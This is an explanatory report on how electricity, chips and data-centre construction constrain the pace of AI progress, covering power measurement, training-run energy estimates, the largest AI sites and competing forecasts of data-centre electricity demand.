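# How Energy and Computing Infrastructure Limit the Pace of AI Progress

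## Background: electricity, computing and AI progress

The artificial intelligence (AI) behind chatbots and coding assistants depends on very large amounts of calculation, done on specialised chips. These chips sit in data centres, buildings that house computers and the cooling and electrical equipment they need. The largest data centres draw as much electricity as a city. Over the past decade, developers have made AI more capable largely by using more calculation, which requires more chips and electricity. The *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the research (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the amount of calculation behind the most demanding models is growing about fivefold a year.

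Growth at that speed needs chips, memory, transformers, turbines and power lines, and the industries that supply them expand at their own pace. If these inputs grow more slowly than AI companies plan, how much would that delay capable systems, and how much would it delay the changes people expect from them?

### The chain of estimates

Working out how much energy and computing infrastructure limit AI progress requires three estimates, each building on the one before. The first is how much compute, or calculation available to an AI system, the supply of electricity and chips allows. The second is how capable AI systems become with that compute and better methods. The third is how much those capabilities change medicine, industry and daily life.

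These steps behave quite differently. Electricity and compute are close to proportional, since twice the power runs twice as many chips of the same type. Each addition of compute improves a model less than the last, and researchers have measured this decline. The step from a capable system to effects in the world is mostly delay. Medical AI that matches human diagnostic accuracy in research settings often needs three to five more years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and physician training, Bengio and colleagues report, whereas coding assistants spread among software developers within one to four years of release. So a 30% shortfall in electricity does not mean a 30% shortfall in new medicines, and estimating the actual effect requires working through each step.

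*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, sets out a similar chain in equations. In the model, investment buys compute, compute automates tasks, and automation raises economic output. The larger economy and the profits from automation then pay for more investment in AI, so a delay early in the chain can reduce the money available for the next round.

Much of the progress also comes from better methods. Algorithmic progress means getting the same capability from less compute, and Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of roughly two to six each year. Researchers often multiply the amount of compute by the efficiency of the algorithms to get "effective compute". For example, a developer with twice the chips and a training method twice as efficient has four times the effective compute.

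### Power and energy

A watt measures the rate of electricity use, and a gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts. A terawatt-hour (TWh) measures the amount of electricity used over a period. A year has 8,760 hours, so a constant draw of 1 GW uses 8.76 TWh a year. Dividing a year's electricity use by 8,760 hours gives the average draw. Seattle uses about 9 TWh a year, or about 1 GW on average, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), gives a central projection of 950 TWh for all data centres in 2030, which is an average draw of about 108 GW.

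That is an average, and grids have to cover peaks. The load in an AI data centre can swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second, according to the IEA. Operators also often ask for a larger grid connection than they use at first. For both reasons, grids need more capacity than the average draw.

A data centre's power figure also depends on where the power is measured. Epoch AI starts at the chip and works outward, using the specifications of a recent Nvidia system. Each watt of chip power requires 1.53 watts at the server, including the ordinary processors and wiring inside it. Switches and other equipment between servers multiply that by 1.14, which gives the site's IT power. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply it by another 1.4 at peak operation, which gives the facility power. Facility power is therefore 2.44 times chip power. A data centre with a facility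 power of 1 GW has about 0.7 GW of IT equipment, of which only about 0.4 GW is AI chips. The last multiplier varies with the cooling system and the local climate, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives about 1.3 as typical. Two power figures for AI are comparable only if they are measured at the same point, because the choice of point can more than double the number.

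### Counting calculation

AI computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or multiplication. Training a leading model takes around 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Ostrovsky (2026) calculates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that this would take about 400 million years if everyone on Earth did one operation per second.

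The H100, an Nvidia graphics processing unit (GPU) that became a standard for AI work, can perform at most about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second at the precision common in training. At that speed, one H100 would take about 3,200 years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and a cluster of 100,000 would take 12 days. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so a more realistic speed is 30% of the peak, at which the cluster would take about 39 days.

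Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert a mixed fleet into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total computing speed. The conversion uses peak speed, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* takes from each chip's specification for 8-bit (low-precision) operations. Because the conversion leaves out memory and the links between chips, the H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower links, counts as a full H100-equivalent even though it gets somewhat less done.

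H100-equivalents grow faster than electricity use because newer chips do more calculation per watt. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported that its computing capacity grew from about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, a nine- or tenfold increase. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's chip fleet grew about 17-fold in H100-equivalents over the same two years.

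### Training, experiments and inference

AI developers use their computers mainly for training, research experiments and inference. Training produces a model by processing enormous amounts of text or images and adjusting the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. A later stage, called post-training, refines the model with selected examples and rewards for good answers. Research experiments take place before and during the final training run, and include small trial runs, generating artificial training data, and training whole models that the company never releases. Inference means running the finished model when somebody uses it.

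By Ostrovsky's figure, one chatbot reply takes on the order of 100 trillion FLOP, so a trillion replies take as much computation as one large training run. ChatGPT alone had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026, who would reach that total with a thousand replies each. Newer uses take more computation: "reasoning" models work through intermediate steps before they answer, and AI agents carry out long tasks with many such steps. The IEA estimates that tasks like these, and generating video, use hundreds or even thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

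The final training run, which gets most of the publicity, takes up a rather small part of the budget. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found that final runs took 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. The final run's share of the computation performed is probably higher than its share of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often. These percentages exclude inference, the compute used to serve users. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 about half of OpenAI's compute went to research and development and half to inference.

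All three uses compete because they can run on largely the same chips, in the same buildings, on the same power supply. A company short of compute has to choose among them, and the effects of that choice appear at different times. Answering fewer customer requests reduces revenue now, while running fewer experiments has little effect this month but may lead to a weaker model next year. A forecast that treats "AI compute" as a single pool for training will leave out this tradeoff.

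### Why more compute has made better models

Developers pay for this because extra compute has improved models with unusual regularity. A language model is trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts new text, so lower is better. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers increase the number of parameters, the amount of data or the compute. Researchers call these curves, which are power laws, scaling laws.

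The gains are small for the effort. Doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by only about 5%, and halving the loss takes about 10,000 times as many, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, explains. For compute the textbook gives

loss ∝ C<sup>−0.050</sup>,

where C is the training compute. Ten times the compute then cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving it would take about a million times the compute. What made the finding influential was that the same curve held over many orders of magnitude. A developer can fit it to a set of cheap, small runs and predict the loss of a very expensive one before paying for it.

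Compute also has to be divided well between model size and data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of word pieces in the training data. So 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP could train a model with a trillion parameters on about 17 trillion word pieces, or a model half the size on twice as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues refined the scaling law by splitting the loss into three parts. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) summarises these as a part that no model can remove, a part due to having too few parameters, and a part due to having too little data. For any amount of compute, one mix of N and D gives the lowest predicted loss. By that analysis, the large models of the time, including GPT-3, had too little data for their size. Correcting the mix produced better models with the same compute, an example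 of algorithmic progress.

These power laws are regularities in data, and they can fail. Each holds only when the other inputs are not in short supply, as *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) stresses, and the exponents are not universal constants. If fresh text runs out, more compute reduces loss by less than the curve predicts. Loss is also an imperfect measure of usefulness. For example, models abruptly got better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, which a smooth loss curve would not have predicted. According to Bengio and colleagues, a growing share of the improvement since early 2025 has come from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, so the curves for initial training describe less of overall progress than they used to.

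### Why a shortage delays progress without stopping it

Data centres are quick to build by the standards of the electricity industry. The IEA gives one to two years as typical, and its *Energy demand from AI* gives two to three years before a site is operational. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, fits both ranges at about two years. A new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies, according to the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025). Lines take longer because they cross many people's land, need permits along the whole route and have to fit into the plans of a shared grid, while a data centre is one company's project on one plot of land, which it can fill with identical racks as they arrive. Power plants also take a long time to build and have high upfront costs, and there are queues for equipment. *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026) gives waits of two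 to three years for transformers and around five for gas turbines.

A company that orders a data centre and its power line on the same day can end up with a finished building before it has a grid connection. Suppose it has chips and halls for 1 GW but a grid connection of only 0.6 GW. It can run 0.6 GW of equipment, and buying more chips doesn't change that. The connection is the binding constraint, the input whose shortage sets the actual rate of growth. Once the connection exceeds 1 GW, chips become the binding constraint. Different places can have different binding constraints at the same time. Spencer and Singh use the term for high-end memory, which limited the number of AI servers that factories worldwide could produce in late 2025 and early 2026. Euronews (2026) quotes the research organisation Interface using it for European grid connections, which were "delaying or redirecting large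 deployments".

Most shortages are likely to delay and redirect AI development rather than stop it. Turbines on back order still arrive eventually, and in the meantime companies can build where the grid has room, burn gas on site, link several smaller data centres by fibre-optic cable, or agree to use less power when the grid is under strain. These workarounds cost money and some create shortages of their own, but existing machines keep running and researchers keep finding ways to use them better. A loss of funding is harder to recover from, since investors who lose confidence may not return on any schedule.

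A single power line that comes a year late causes a one-time delay of about a year, but slower growth in compute causes a delay that grows over time. If compute grows fivefold a year, a hundredfold increase takes 2.9 years. At 2.5-fold a year, it takes 5.0 years, a delay of about two years. For a ten-thousandfold increase, the times are 5.7 and 10.1 years, so the delay doubles to more than four years.

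Continued improvements in methods would shorten these delays. If methods improved threefold a year regardless of compute, a hundredfold rise in effective compute would take 1.7 years at the faster rate of compute growth and 2.3 years at the slower one, a delay of about seven months. But researchers find better methods partly by running experiments on the same scarce machines. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model this in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They separate training compute from experiment compute and assume that experiment compute, rather than the number or skill of researchers, limits how fast methods improve. Under that assumption, slower compute growth eventually slows improvement in methods proportionally, and most of the reduction in delay disappears. They call the assumption contestable, and it excludes the possibility that AI systems do enough of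 the research to speed it up without more chips.

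## Working out how much electricity AI uses

Forecasting how far electricity will slow AI requires converting compute into power. AI companies rarely publish enough data to do this directly, so analysts estimate the power of a single training run from its size, and that of the whole industry from chip sales, satellite images and energy statistics. Careful estimates can differ by a factor of two or three, often because analysts measure power at different points or on different dates.

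### From compute to power

Two formulas turn a training run into chips and then into power:

chips needed = total FLOP ÷ (seconds × peak FLOP per second per chip × share of peak achieved)

power = chips × facility watts per chip

A run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP that lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, would need about 165,000 H100s. At 35% of its peak of about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, each chip does 3.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second, or about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP over the whole run. At 1.31 kilowatts (kW) of facility power per chip, the run would need 217 megawatts (MW), or 0.217 GW. Over 2,400 hours, it would use 520 gigawatt-hours (GWh), or 0.52 TWh.

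To train the same model in 50 days, a developer would need twice the chips and twice the power, but the same amount of energy. Whether a site can host a run therefore depends on how much power it can supply, not on the total energy the run uses.

The share of peak is an uncertain input. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, gives 30–40% as typical. The example run would need 253 MW at 30% and 190 MW at 40%.

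*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the 1.31 kW figure. It puts the design load of a site with 100,000 H100s at about 131 MW, or 1.31 kW per H100. That load includes the maximum draw of each eight-H100 server, which is 8.5 kW, plus enough cooling for all but the hottest hours and a 5% margin. A builder has to provide for that load, but the site will usually draw less. The same server averages 7.3 kW during training. Using that average and removing the margin lowers the energy estimate for the example run from 520 GWh to about 425 GWh.

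### Checking the method against Grok 4

Epoch AI estimates that Elon Musk's company xAI used 310 GWh to train Grok 4, a model it released in July 2025. The calculation is

246 million H100-hours × 0.7 kW × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 ≈ 310 GWh.

The 0.7 kW is the chip's maximum draw. The next two multipliers add the rest of the computing hardware, then cooling and electrical losses. The last one adjusts for the average draw during training, which is about three-quarters of the peak.

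The example run uses 1.7 times as much energy, almost entirely because it uses more chip-hours (397 million against 246 million). Energy per chip-hour is almost the same, at 1.31 and 1.26 kilowatt-hours, but this is partly a coincidence, because the example's 1.31 kW is a peak figure and Epoch AI's 1.26 kW is an average. Epoch AI's peak figure would be 1.7 kW per chip, which would raise the example run's power requirement from 217 MW to 282 MW. Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 1, the site in Memphis where xAI trained Grok 4, fits the higher figure. In September 2024 the site had 139 MW of IT power for 100,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.39 kW per chip before cooling.

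The chip-hour figure for Grok 4 seems low. EPRI estimates that its predecessor, Grok 3, took about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If Grok 4 took 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, each chip averaged 56% of the peak used above, well over the typical range. xAI may have done some of the training with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, or the run may have been smaller. Epoch AI worked largely from xAI's public statements, which it describes as often vague, so a gap of this size between two estimates is not surprising.

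### Why power grows more slowly than compute

Training compute for the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2018, while the power needed to train them has grown only about 2.2-fold. Better chips absorb part of the difference. Among widely used AI chips, calculation per watt has improved by about 40% a year, and among a broader set of graphics processors by 26%. Developers have also let training runs go on for longer, by about 26% more each year, which spreads the same energy over more days. EPRI combines these as

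4 (compute) ÷ 1.26 (run length) ÷ 1.4 (efficiency) = 2.27 (power).

The 2.2-fold figure comes from a separate calculation based on the hardware developers disclosed for each model, so the two methods roughly confirm each other. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a cluster that drew 22 MW, and about two years later xAI trained Grok 3 at a site with a peak capacity of about 150 MW.

Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI, and the record for power has doubled every ten months, according to its *AI energy use*. At these rates, computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year and power 2.3-fold. Dividing one by the other gives another estimate of the improvement in compute per watt, about 43% a year, which is close to the 40% for the chips themselves. Growth in computing has also sped up. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found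 that leading performance doubled every nine months from 2019 to 2025.

### The forecast of 4 to 16 GW for one run

EPRI and Epoch AI used the same formula in August 2025 to forecast the largest training run of 2030. They assumed that training compute would grow 4.2-fold a year (range 3.6 to 4.9) and that hardware efficiency would improve by 33–52% a year. The higher efficiency figure includes the gain from switching from 16-bit to 8-bit training.

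They assumed that training runs would lengthen by only 10–20% a year, more slowly than in the past. Many runs already take about 100 days, and companies are under pressure to release new models every few months. Run length also has a theoretical limit of 14 or 15 months, because a run that started later with better chips and methods would overtake a longer one.

Sampling at random from these ranges gave a central estimate of 2.6-fold growth in power per year, with a range of 2.2 to 2.9. At those rates, power would rise from about 100 MW in early 2025 to 1–2 GW by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030. These figures are for the facility's peak power, including cooling.

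The assumption about compute matters most. The table varies one assumption at a time and keeps the other two in the middle of their ranges. Every case starts at 100 MW and grows for about four and three-quarter years.

| Assumption varied | Range, growth per year | Power of the largest run in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.6× to 4.9× | 4.3 to 18 GW |
| Hardware efficiency | 1.33× to 1.52× | 12 to 6.5 GW |
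| Run length | 1.10× to 1.20× | 11 to 7.2 GW |

The range for compute is the easiest to doubt, because EPRI based it on the statistical uncertainty in past growth and didn't include the possibility that the trend ends. EPRI says fourfold annual growth must eventually slow, "almost certainly by the 2030s", partly because of cost. The cost of training the largest models has grown 2.4-fold a year, and at that rate a single cluster would cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. If compute grew threefold a year from the start, the same calculation would give 1.8 GW, far below the published range.

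The assumptions also affect one another. If runs stop getting longer, a developer can build a bigger cluster to keep compute on trend, or accept slower growth in compute. The top of the range assumes that developers always build the bigger cluster. EPRI and Epoch AI also did not model in detail whether anyone could supply the power. According to Epoch AI's summary, the lower end is consistent with announced plans for multi-gigawatt sites, but growth at the upper end may not be feasible. So 16 GW is best read as the power developers would want if every trend held.

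### Counting chips

The broadest estimate of AI's current power use starts from chip sales. Epoch AI takes the number of AI chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold since 2022, multiplies the number of each type by its rated power, and multiplies the total by 2.5 to convert chip power to facility power. The result is about 30 GW at the end of 2025, close to the peak demand of New York State.

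This is the power those chips would need if they all ran at full load at once, including chips still in a warehouse or waiting for work. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a much lower figure, "over 10 gigawatts", from the same database in January 2026. That figure probably covers the chips alone, since dividing 30 GW by the overhead multiplier of 2.5 gives 12 GW.

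EPRI's white paper assumed 10 GW of AI capacity worldwide for 2025. Much of the threefold difference from the newer estimate is due to timing, since EPRI's evidence covered mid-2024 and the start of 2025. The chip count it used also included only Nvidia and Google, and assumed 1.5 kW per H100-equivalent, compared with 1.75 kW per H100 in the newer method. It matters which estimate a projection to 2030 starts from, because applying the same growth rate to both would preserve the threefold difference.

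### Official statistics and company disclosures

No meter records AI's electricity use separately. A utility can measure how much electricity a building uses, but not which of its servers are doing AI work. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* explains that even the standard figures for data centres as a whole come from models. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, estimates consumption from equipment shipments and assumptions about how heavily operators use it. The IEA extends that method to the world. EPRI's newer estimates are based on existing and announced construction projects and assumptions about how many will be finished.

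The three sets of estimates agree well for recent years. The laboratory estimates that US data centres used 176 TWh in 2023, and for 2024 the IEA gives 183 TWh and EPRI 177–192 TWh. This is an improvement, since Mytton notes that estimates used to vary widely. But these figures cover all data centres, and AI's share is less certain. EPRI cites two analyses, from the IEA and the research organisation RAND, that attribute to AI 15% of the 415 TWh that data centres used worldwide in 2024.

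Company disclosures are often the most precise evidence for a single site. SpaceX, which now owns xAI's data centres, listed chip counts and megawatts in the filing for its share offering, and Oracle told investors how many buildings it had delivered at a site in Texas. But companies choose what to disclose and where to measure it, so their figures can't be added up to get an industry total.

### Reconciling 30 GW with the energy statistics

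The 15% share works out at about 62 TWh for AI in 2024. According to the IEA, consumption by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025, which brings it to about 93 TWh, an average draw of just under 11 GW. The figure of 30 GW of chips is nearly three times that, and the difference needs explaining.

Most of the gap between the two figures comes from differences in what they measure. The chip figure is for the end of the year, while the energy figure covers all of 2025. EPRI estimates that the power needs of installed AI chips grow by 64% a year, and Ostrovsky says data centre power requirements roughly double each year, so the chip figure was a quarter to a third lower in the middle of the year. Chips also take time to install, and Epoch AI assumes about three months between sale and use. Once running, AI data centres typically draw an average of 60–80% of their capacity.

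| Step | Power |
|---|---|
| All AI chips sold by the end of 2025, at full load | 30 GW |
| Middle of 2025 instead of the end | 21 to 23 GW |
| Three months between sale and use | 18 to 21 GW |
| Average draw of 70% of capacity | 12.5 to 14.5 GW |
| Average draw from the energy statistics | just under 11 GW |

The remaining gap is 15–35%. AI chips in general-purpose data centres could explain some of it, since the 50% growth figure covers only AI-focused sites. Retired chips or an error in the 15% share could also contribute. The two methods aren't fully independent, because the IEA also used chip shipments. Still, AI's average power draw in 2025 was probably between 11 and 15 GW, or 20–27% of what all data centres used.

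### Looking from above

Satellite images and permits show where the power goes and when each building starts using it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its analysts find and measure sites. AI chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment usually sits outside, where a satellite can photograph it. The analysts count the cooling units and fans, estimate how much heat they can remove, and use that estimate to calculate the IT power inside. Permits for backup generators, company statements and sometimes drone footage provide further checks.

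At a Google site in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. But for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, the same method gave 1.5 GW, far too much for the building's size, because the analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. They now estimate that 80% of their IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

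According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, its database covered 86 sites in September 2026, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. By the end of November the database had 99 sites, with 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power, and in early December Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46%. If the uncovered sites use about as much power per unit of compute, the world total is about 44 GW of facility power. But coverage could be as low as 30% or as high as 79%, so the total could be between 26 and 68 GW.

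Extending the chip-sales figure of 30 GW by 11 months at the growth rates above gives 47–57 GW. That is reasonably close to the satellite total of 44 GW, but only weak confirmation, because Epoch AI calculates coverage by comparing its sites with chip sales, so an error in the sales data would affect both totals. The satellite total may also be slightly low, since the database concentrates on sites that opened in 2024 or later, and their newer chips do more work per watt. A fair central estimate for late 2026 is 45–55 GW of capacity, with an average draw of perhaps 30–40 GW.

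### The largest sites

The five largest sites in Epoch AI's database at the end of November 2026 had 4.4 GW of IT power between them.

| Site | Owner | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
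| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

New Carlisle, which Anthropic uses, ranks second by power but third by compute. It needs about 1.27 kW of IT power for each H100-equivalent, compared with 0.81–0.88 kW at the other four sites, so a site's power is only a rough guide to its compute.

Rankings like this change quickly. On 6 November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still listed New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 second, at 946 MW. Rankings also depend on what counts as one site. Epoch AI usually groups buildings less than 10 km apart. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes another ranking in which the top two sites are Google clusters around Omaha and Columbus, each including several campuses.

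A training run can also be smaller or larger than a single site. Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceXAI all use Colossus 2, and a single owner may split a site between training, experiments and inference. The largest site that Epoch AI expects by 2028, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, would have about 2.3 GW of IT power, so a 4 GW run in 2030 would need a much bigger site or several linked ones. Google has already trained models across data centres in different metropolitan areas.

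### Announced, built and operating

Stargate Abilene, which Oracle equips for OpenAI, shows how easy it is to count capacity too early. The plan was for eight buildings with 1.2 GW of facility power in total. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) listed 0.6 GW as operating. Four buildings looked complete in satellite images, but Oracle said that month that 200 MW was operational, which matches the IT power of two buildings. Epoch AI's summary of the article now gives 0.3 GW. The announced figure was four times that, and Epoch AI's earlier figure was twice as high, even though it had satellite images.

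The rest of the site followed within months. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives 412 MW of IT power in May, 618 MW in September and, based on how long earlier buildings took, an estimated 824 MW in November. The September figure is the firmest because Oracle gave it to investors.

The original 1.2 GW and the current 824 MW describe the same eight buildings. The 1.2 GW total counts facility power, about 147 MW per building, while the 824 MW total counts only IT power, about 103 MW per building. A reader who overlooked this difference might conclude that a third of the site was missing.

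The same confusion arose over Colossus 2. SpaceX stated in its filing that the first group of about 110,000 Nvidia chips there had "approximately 210 megawatts of compute power". Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* interprets this as the power of the servers alone. Adding network switches and other computing equipment gives 239 MW of IT power, and at Epoch AI's usual multiplier of 1.4 the facility power would be about 335 MW. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that satellite images showed 350 MW of cooling capacity, against claims of 1 GW for the site. Only the 1 GW figure was wrong for that date. The others measure different things, and a forecaster who took 210 MW as facility power would understate the site's power by more than a third.

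### Falling energy per task and rising use

The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. Chips become only 26–40% more energy-efficient a year, so most of that fall must come from software, such as smaller models that do the same job and better ways of running them.

A simple chatbot exchange now uses very little electricity. Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours (Wh), less than a microwave uses in ten seconds. Epoch AI had earlier estimated 0.3 Wh for a ChatGPT query. Ostrovsky's estimate includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, so the difference is not evidence that queries now use more energy.

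If a billion people each sent ten such messages a day, the messages would use 6 GWh a day. That is an average draw of 0.25 GW, about 2% of AI's average draw in 2025. An estimate based only on chat messages therefore leaves out nearly all of AI's electricity use, including training, experiments and much heavier kinds of inference.

Because agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple query, even a small shift towards them can outweigh the falling energy per task. If one task in a hundred moves to an agent that uses 1,000 times as much energy, average energy per task rises elevenfold, enough to cancel a year of the IEA's tenfold improvement. Mytton points out that agents also rely more on ordinary processors, memory and storage to coordinate their work, so a count of AI chips alone captures less of the total electricity use.

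So far, growth in use has outpaced efficiency. According to the IEA, major AI providers reported about three times as many active users and five times as much revenue over the year, while electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by half. In the 2010s, by contrast, digital services grew rapidly with only a modest rise in electricity use, because companies moved their work from inefficient server rooms into large, well-run data centres. Mytton argues that AI developers can't repeat that saving because they start in such data centres. Google's sites already use only 9% more electricity than their computing equipment does, which leaves little to gain from better cooling.

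Long-range models can underestimate this growth. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) simulates US demand to 2050 by multiplying the amount of AI calculation by the energy each calculation takes. If efficiency doubles every 2.34 years until 2035, simulated electricity use falls so low that the paper treats the result as a stress test. Yet chips have improved at close to that rate, about 34% a year, while AI's electricity use rose rapidly. The model assumes that demand for AI grows mainly with income, which leaves little room for use to jump when AI becomes able to do new kinds of work.

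Better algorithms don't always save power. The faster matrix multiplication method that OpenAI published in October 2026 needs fewer operations for very large matrices, but chips process matrices in small blocks, where the extra steps in such methods usually use more energy than they save. A power forecast should not include savings from it without measurements on real chips.

When power is scarce, developers are likely to use efficiency gains to do more computation. EPRI says of its own forecast that a breakthrough in chip efficiency might speed up compute growth without reducing power demand. If a company with a fixed 1 GW connection replaces its chips with ones that are 40% more efficient, it gets 40% more compute, the same increase it would get from another 0.4 GW with the old chips.

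## Reading forecasts of data-centre electricity demand

Published forecasts of US data-centre capacity in 2030 differ by up to about 100 GW, roughly twice the country's capacity at the end of 2025. Utility Dive (2026) reported that figure in July, citing an analyst at BloombergNEF, Bloomberg's energy research arm. The forecasts differ partly because forecasters disagree about the future, and partly because they count different things and disagree about how much electricity data centres use today.

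### Four ways to make a forecast

The IEA and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory base their forecasts on equipment shipments. They estimate how many servers, drives and network switches manufacturers will ship, how long owners will keep them, how heavily they will be used and how much cooling they will need. The method works well for the near future, since much of the equipment that will run next year already exists or is on order. But shipment forecasts reach only a few years ahead, and the method underestimates demand when a new kind of machine arrives. In 2016 the laboratory expected US data centres to use about 73 TWh in 2020. By its later estimates, they had passed that level in 2018 and reached 176 TWh in 2023, partly because of servers built for AI. The method overestimates demand if chips sit in warehouses or owners retire them early.

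Extending a trend takes much less data. A forecaster measures past growth and assumes that its causes will persist, but small differences in the growth rate compound into large differences in the forecast. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would draw 30 GW at full load. If that total grew at EPRI's rate of 64% a year, it would reach 356 GW in 2030. If it doubled every year, it would reach 960 GW. At 70% of full load, the chips in the doubling case would use about 5,900 TWh a year, more than a sixth of the 33,600 TWh that the IEA expects the whole world to use in 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. Long extrapolations of fast growth are usually too high, because money, factories or customers run out first.

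Utilities and grid operators forecast demand by adding up requests from customers who want to connect. The total is too high unless somebody removes duplicate requests and projects that will never find a tenant. BloombergNEF works from a similar list, of announced projects, but counts only what it expects developers to finish. Both kinds of list can also lead to forecasts that are too low, because they leave out projects that nobody has announced yet. Utility forecasts collected in February 2024 pointed to about 400 TWh of data-centre demand by 2035 in the regions with organised power markets, excluding cryptocurrency mining, according to S&P Global (2026), a financial data company. S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* forecasts that US data-centre demand will reach 728 TWh by 2030. The two figures cover somewhat different areas, but that explains only part of the difference.

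In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert forecast was that AI will use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030. Experts can allow for things that a model of server shipments leaves out, such as a financial crash. But they also read the published forecasts, so their median is not independent evidence and is probably biased towards the forecasts that were current when they answered.

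### The main forecasts

The newest world figure is from the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*. In its Stated Policies Scenario, which follows the policies governments have adopted or announced, data centres would use roughly 1,000 TWh a year by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) contains the year's most discussed US forecast, 194 GW by 2035. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2026) adds a high-growth case to its baseline by raising the annual growth rate by 30% up to 2030 and by 25% up to 2035.

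| Forecaster | Date | What it covers | Forecast | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | April 2026 | World, all data centres | 485 TWh in 2025, 950 TWh in 2030; AI-focused sites triple | Equipment, with supply limits |
| IEA, in Euronews | November 2026 | World, all data centres | About 1,000 TWh in 2030 | Policy scenario |
| Lawrence Berkeley | December 2024 | US, all data centres | 325–580 TWh in 2028 | Equipment |
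| EPRI and Epoch AI | August 2025 | US, AI only | 50 GW or more in 2030 | Trend |
| Forecasting Research Institute | – | US, AI only | 7.4% of electricity by the end of 2030 | Expert survey |
| Rhodium Group | April 2026 | US, all data centres | 10% of generation in 2030 and 12% in 2035; high case 14% and 18% | Growth-rate scenarios |
| BloombergNEF | July 2026 | US, all data centres | 118 GW in 2030, 194 GW in 2035 | Announced projects, discounted |
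| BloombergNEF | July 2026 | US, AI servers only | 207 GW by 2033 | AI chip sales |

The IEA's projection of data-centre electricity demand in 2030 has changed little, from about 945 TWh in April 2025 to 950 TWh a year later and about 1,000 TWh in November 2026. BloombergNEF's forecast for the US in 2035 rose from about 78 GW in April 2025 to 106 GW that December, then by 83% to 194 GW the following July, according to Tom's Hardware's *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (2026). BloombergNEF attributes the latest increase mainly to the pipeline of announced projects, which grew by 101 GW in about seven months. Forecasts based on announced projects will be volatile because the volume of announcements is volatile.

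Labels such as "conservative" help very little in judging a forecast. When BloombergNEF published its 106 GW forecast, Utility Dive described it as one of the more aggressive estimates to date, while Axios' *Data centers' power demand surging faster, new analysis shows* (2025) called it pretty conservative compared with those of Goldman Sachs, BCG and McKinsey. BloombergNEF now expects US data-centre demand to pass 106 GW by 2030.

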